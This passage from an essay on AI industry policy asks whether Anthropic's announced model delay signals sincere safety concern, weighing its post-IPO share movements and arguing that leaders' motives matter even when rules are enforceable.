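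But Anthropic's stock had not traded long enough to establish what a normal daily move was. November 30 was only its seventh day of trading, and it had moved by 10 percent or more on at least three of the first six. It closed 17 percent above the offer price on its first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell by more than 10 percent on its second (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On Friday, November 27, the last session before Amodei's essay, it gained 10.98 percent while the Nasdaq rose about 2.3 percent (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*). Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain, as before, leaves a rise of almost 9 points on a day without an essay.

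Investors also had other news on November 30. After a weekend of rumors, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 10 to 12 percent, which Amodei's delay can hardly explain. Alphabet, an Anthropic competitor, gained 7.4 percent. 정 also mentioned bargain hunters, since Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

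The timing of the rise within the day is another reason for doubt. Traders could already read about the delay when the market opened, and Nolan put the gain at that point at roughly 7 percent. More than half of the day's rise came later. The delay was also not entirely new information, because the prospectus had disclosed a similar delay by November 19.

Even if the essay caused the entire rise, investors could have had several reasons for reacting that way. They might have thought that better security made a disastrous theft less likely, that a model needing so much protection must be very good, or that a six-week delay didn't matter. None of these reasons would show what Amodei intended. A price rise would affect whether the delay counts as a costly signal only if he had expected the rise when he chose to delay, and the prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could hurt the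 business.

Anthropic's response to a fall in its share price would be more informative. If the shares drop on news of a delay and the company extends the delay anyway, the publicity explanation becomes much less plausible.

### Does motive matter if a rule is enforceable?

Some readers will find guessing about motives beside the point. If Congress required a 60-day waiting period, or a judge ordered OpenAI to change how it tests its models, the companies would have to comply whether their leaders were sincerely afraid or only pretending. An enforceable rule would also still apply after a sincere chief executive retired or lost an argument with the board.

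This is a strong argument for spending more effort on laws than on working out Amodei's motives. But few of the restraints of 2026 are enforceable, and motive helps to predict whether companies will keep the rest when they start to hurt the company. Suppose that in January Anthropic's security work is unfinished, OpenAI has just released a better model, and Anthropic's shares have fallen by a fifth. A leader who fears that someone will steal the weights would extend the delay. A leader who wanted publicity would already have it, and would start training. A leader who mainly wanted to keep researchers would decide based on how many were threatening to leave.

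Fear doesn't guarantee restraint, however. Anthropic's leaders may have been just as frightened when they withdrew their promise to pause as when they made it. People who think they are less dangerous than their rivals have a sincere reason to race, as Altman's 2015 email shows. To predict what such leaders will do, outsiders need to know both whether the leaders are afraid and whether they think slowing down would help.

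Motive would still matter after a law had passed. Suppose the law blocked the release of any model that scored above 60 on a test of dangerous abilities, and a lab had a model that scored 59 but seemed more dangerous than its score. The lab would tell the regulator if it wanted the law to work, but would release the model if it had supported the law only for show.
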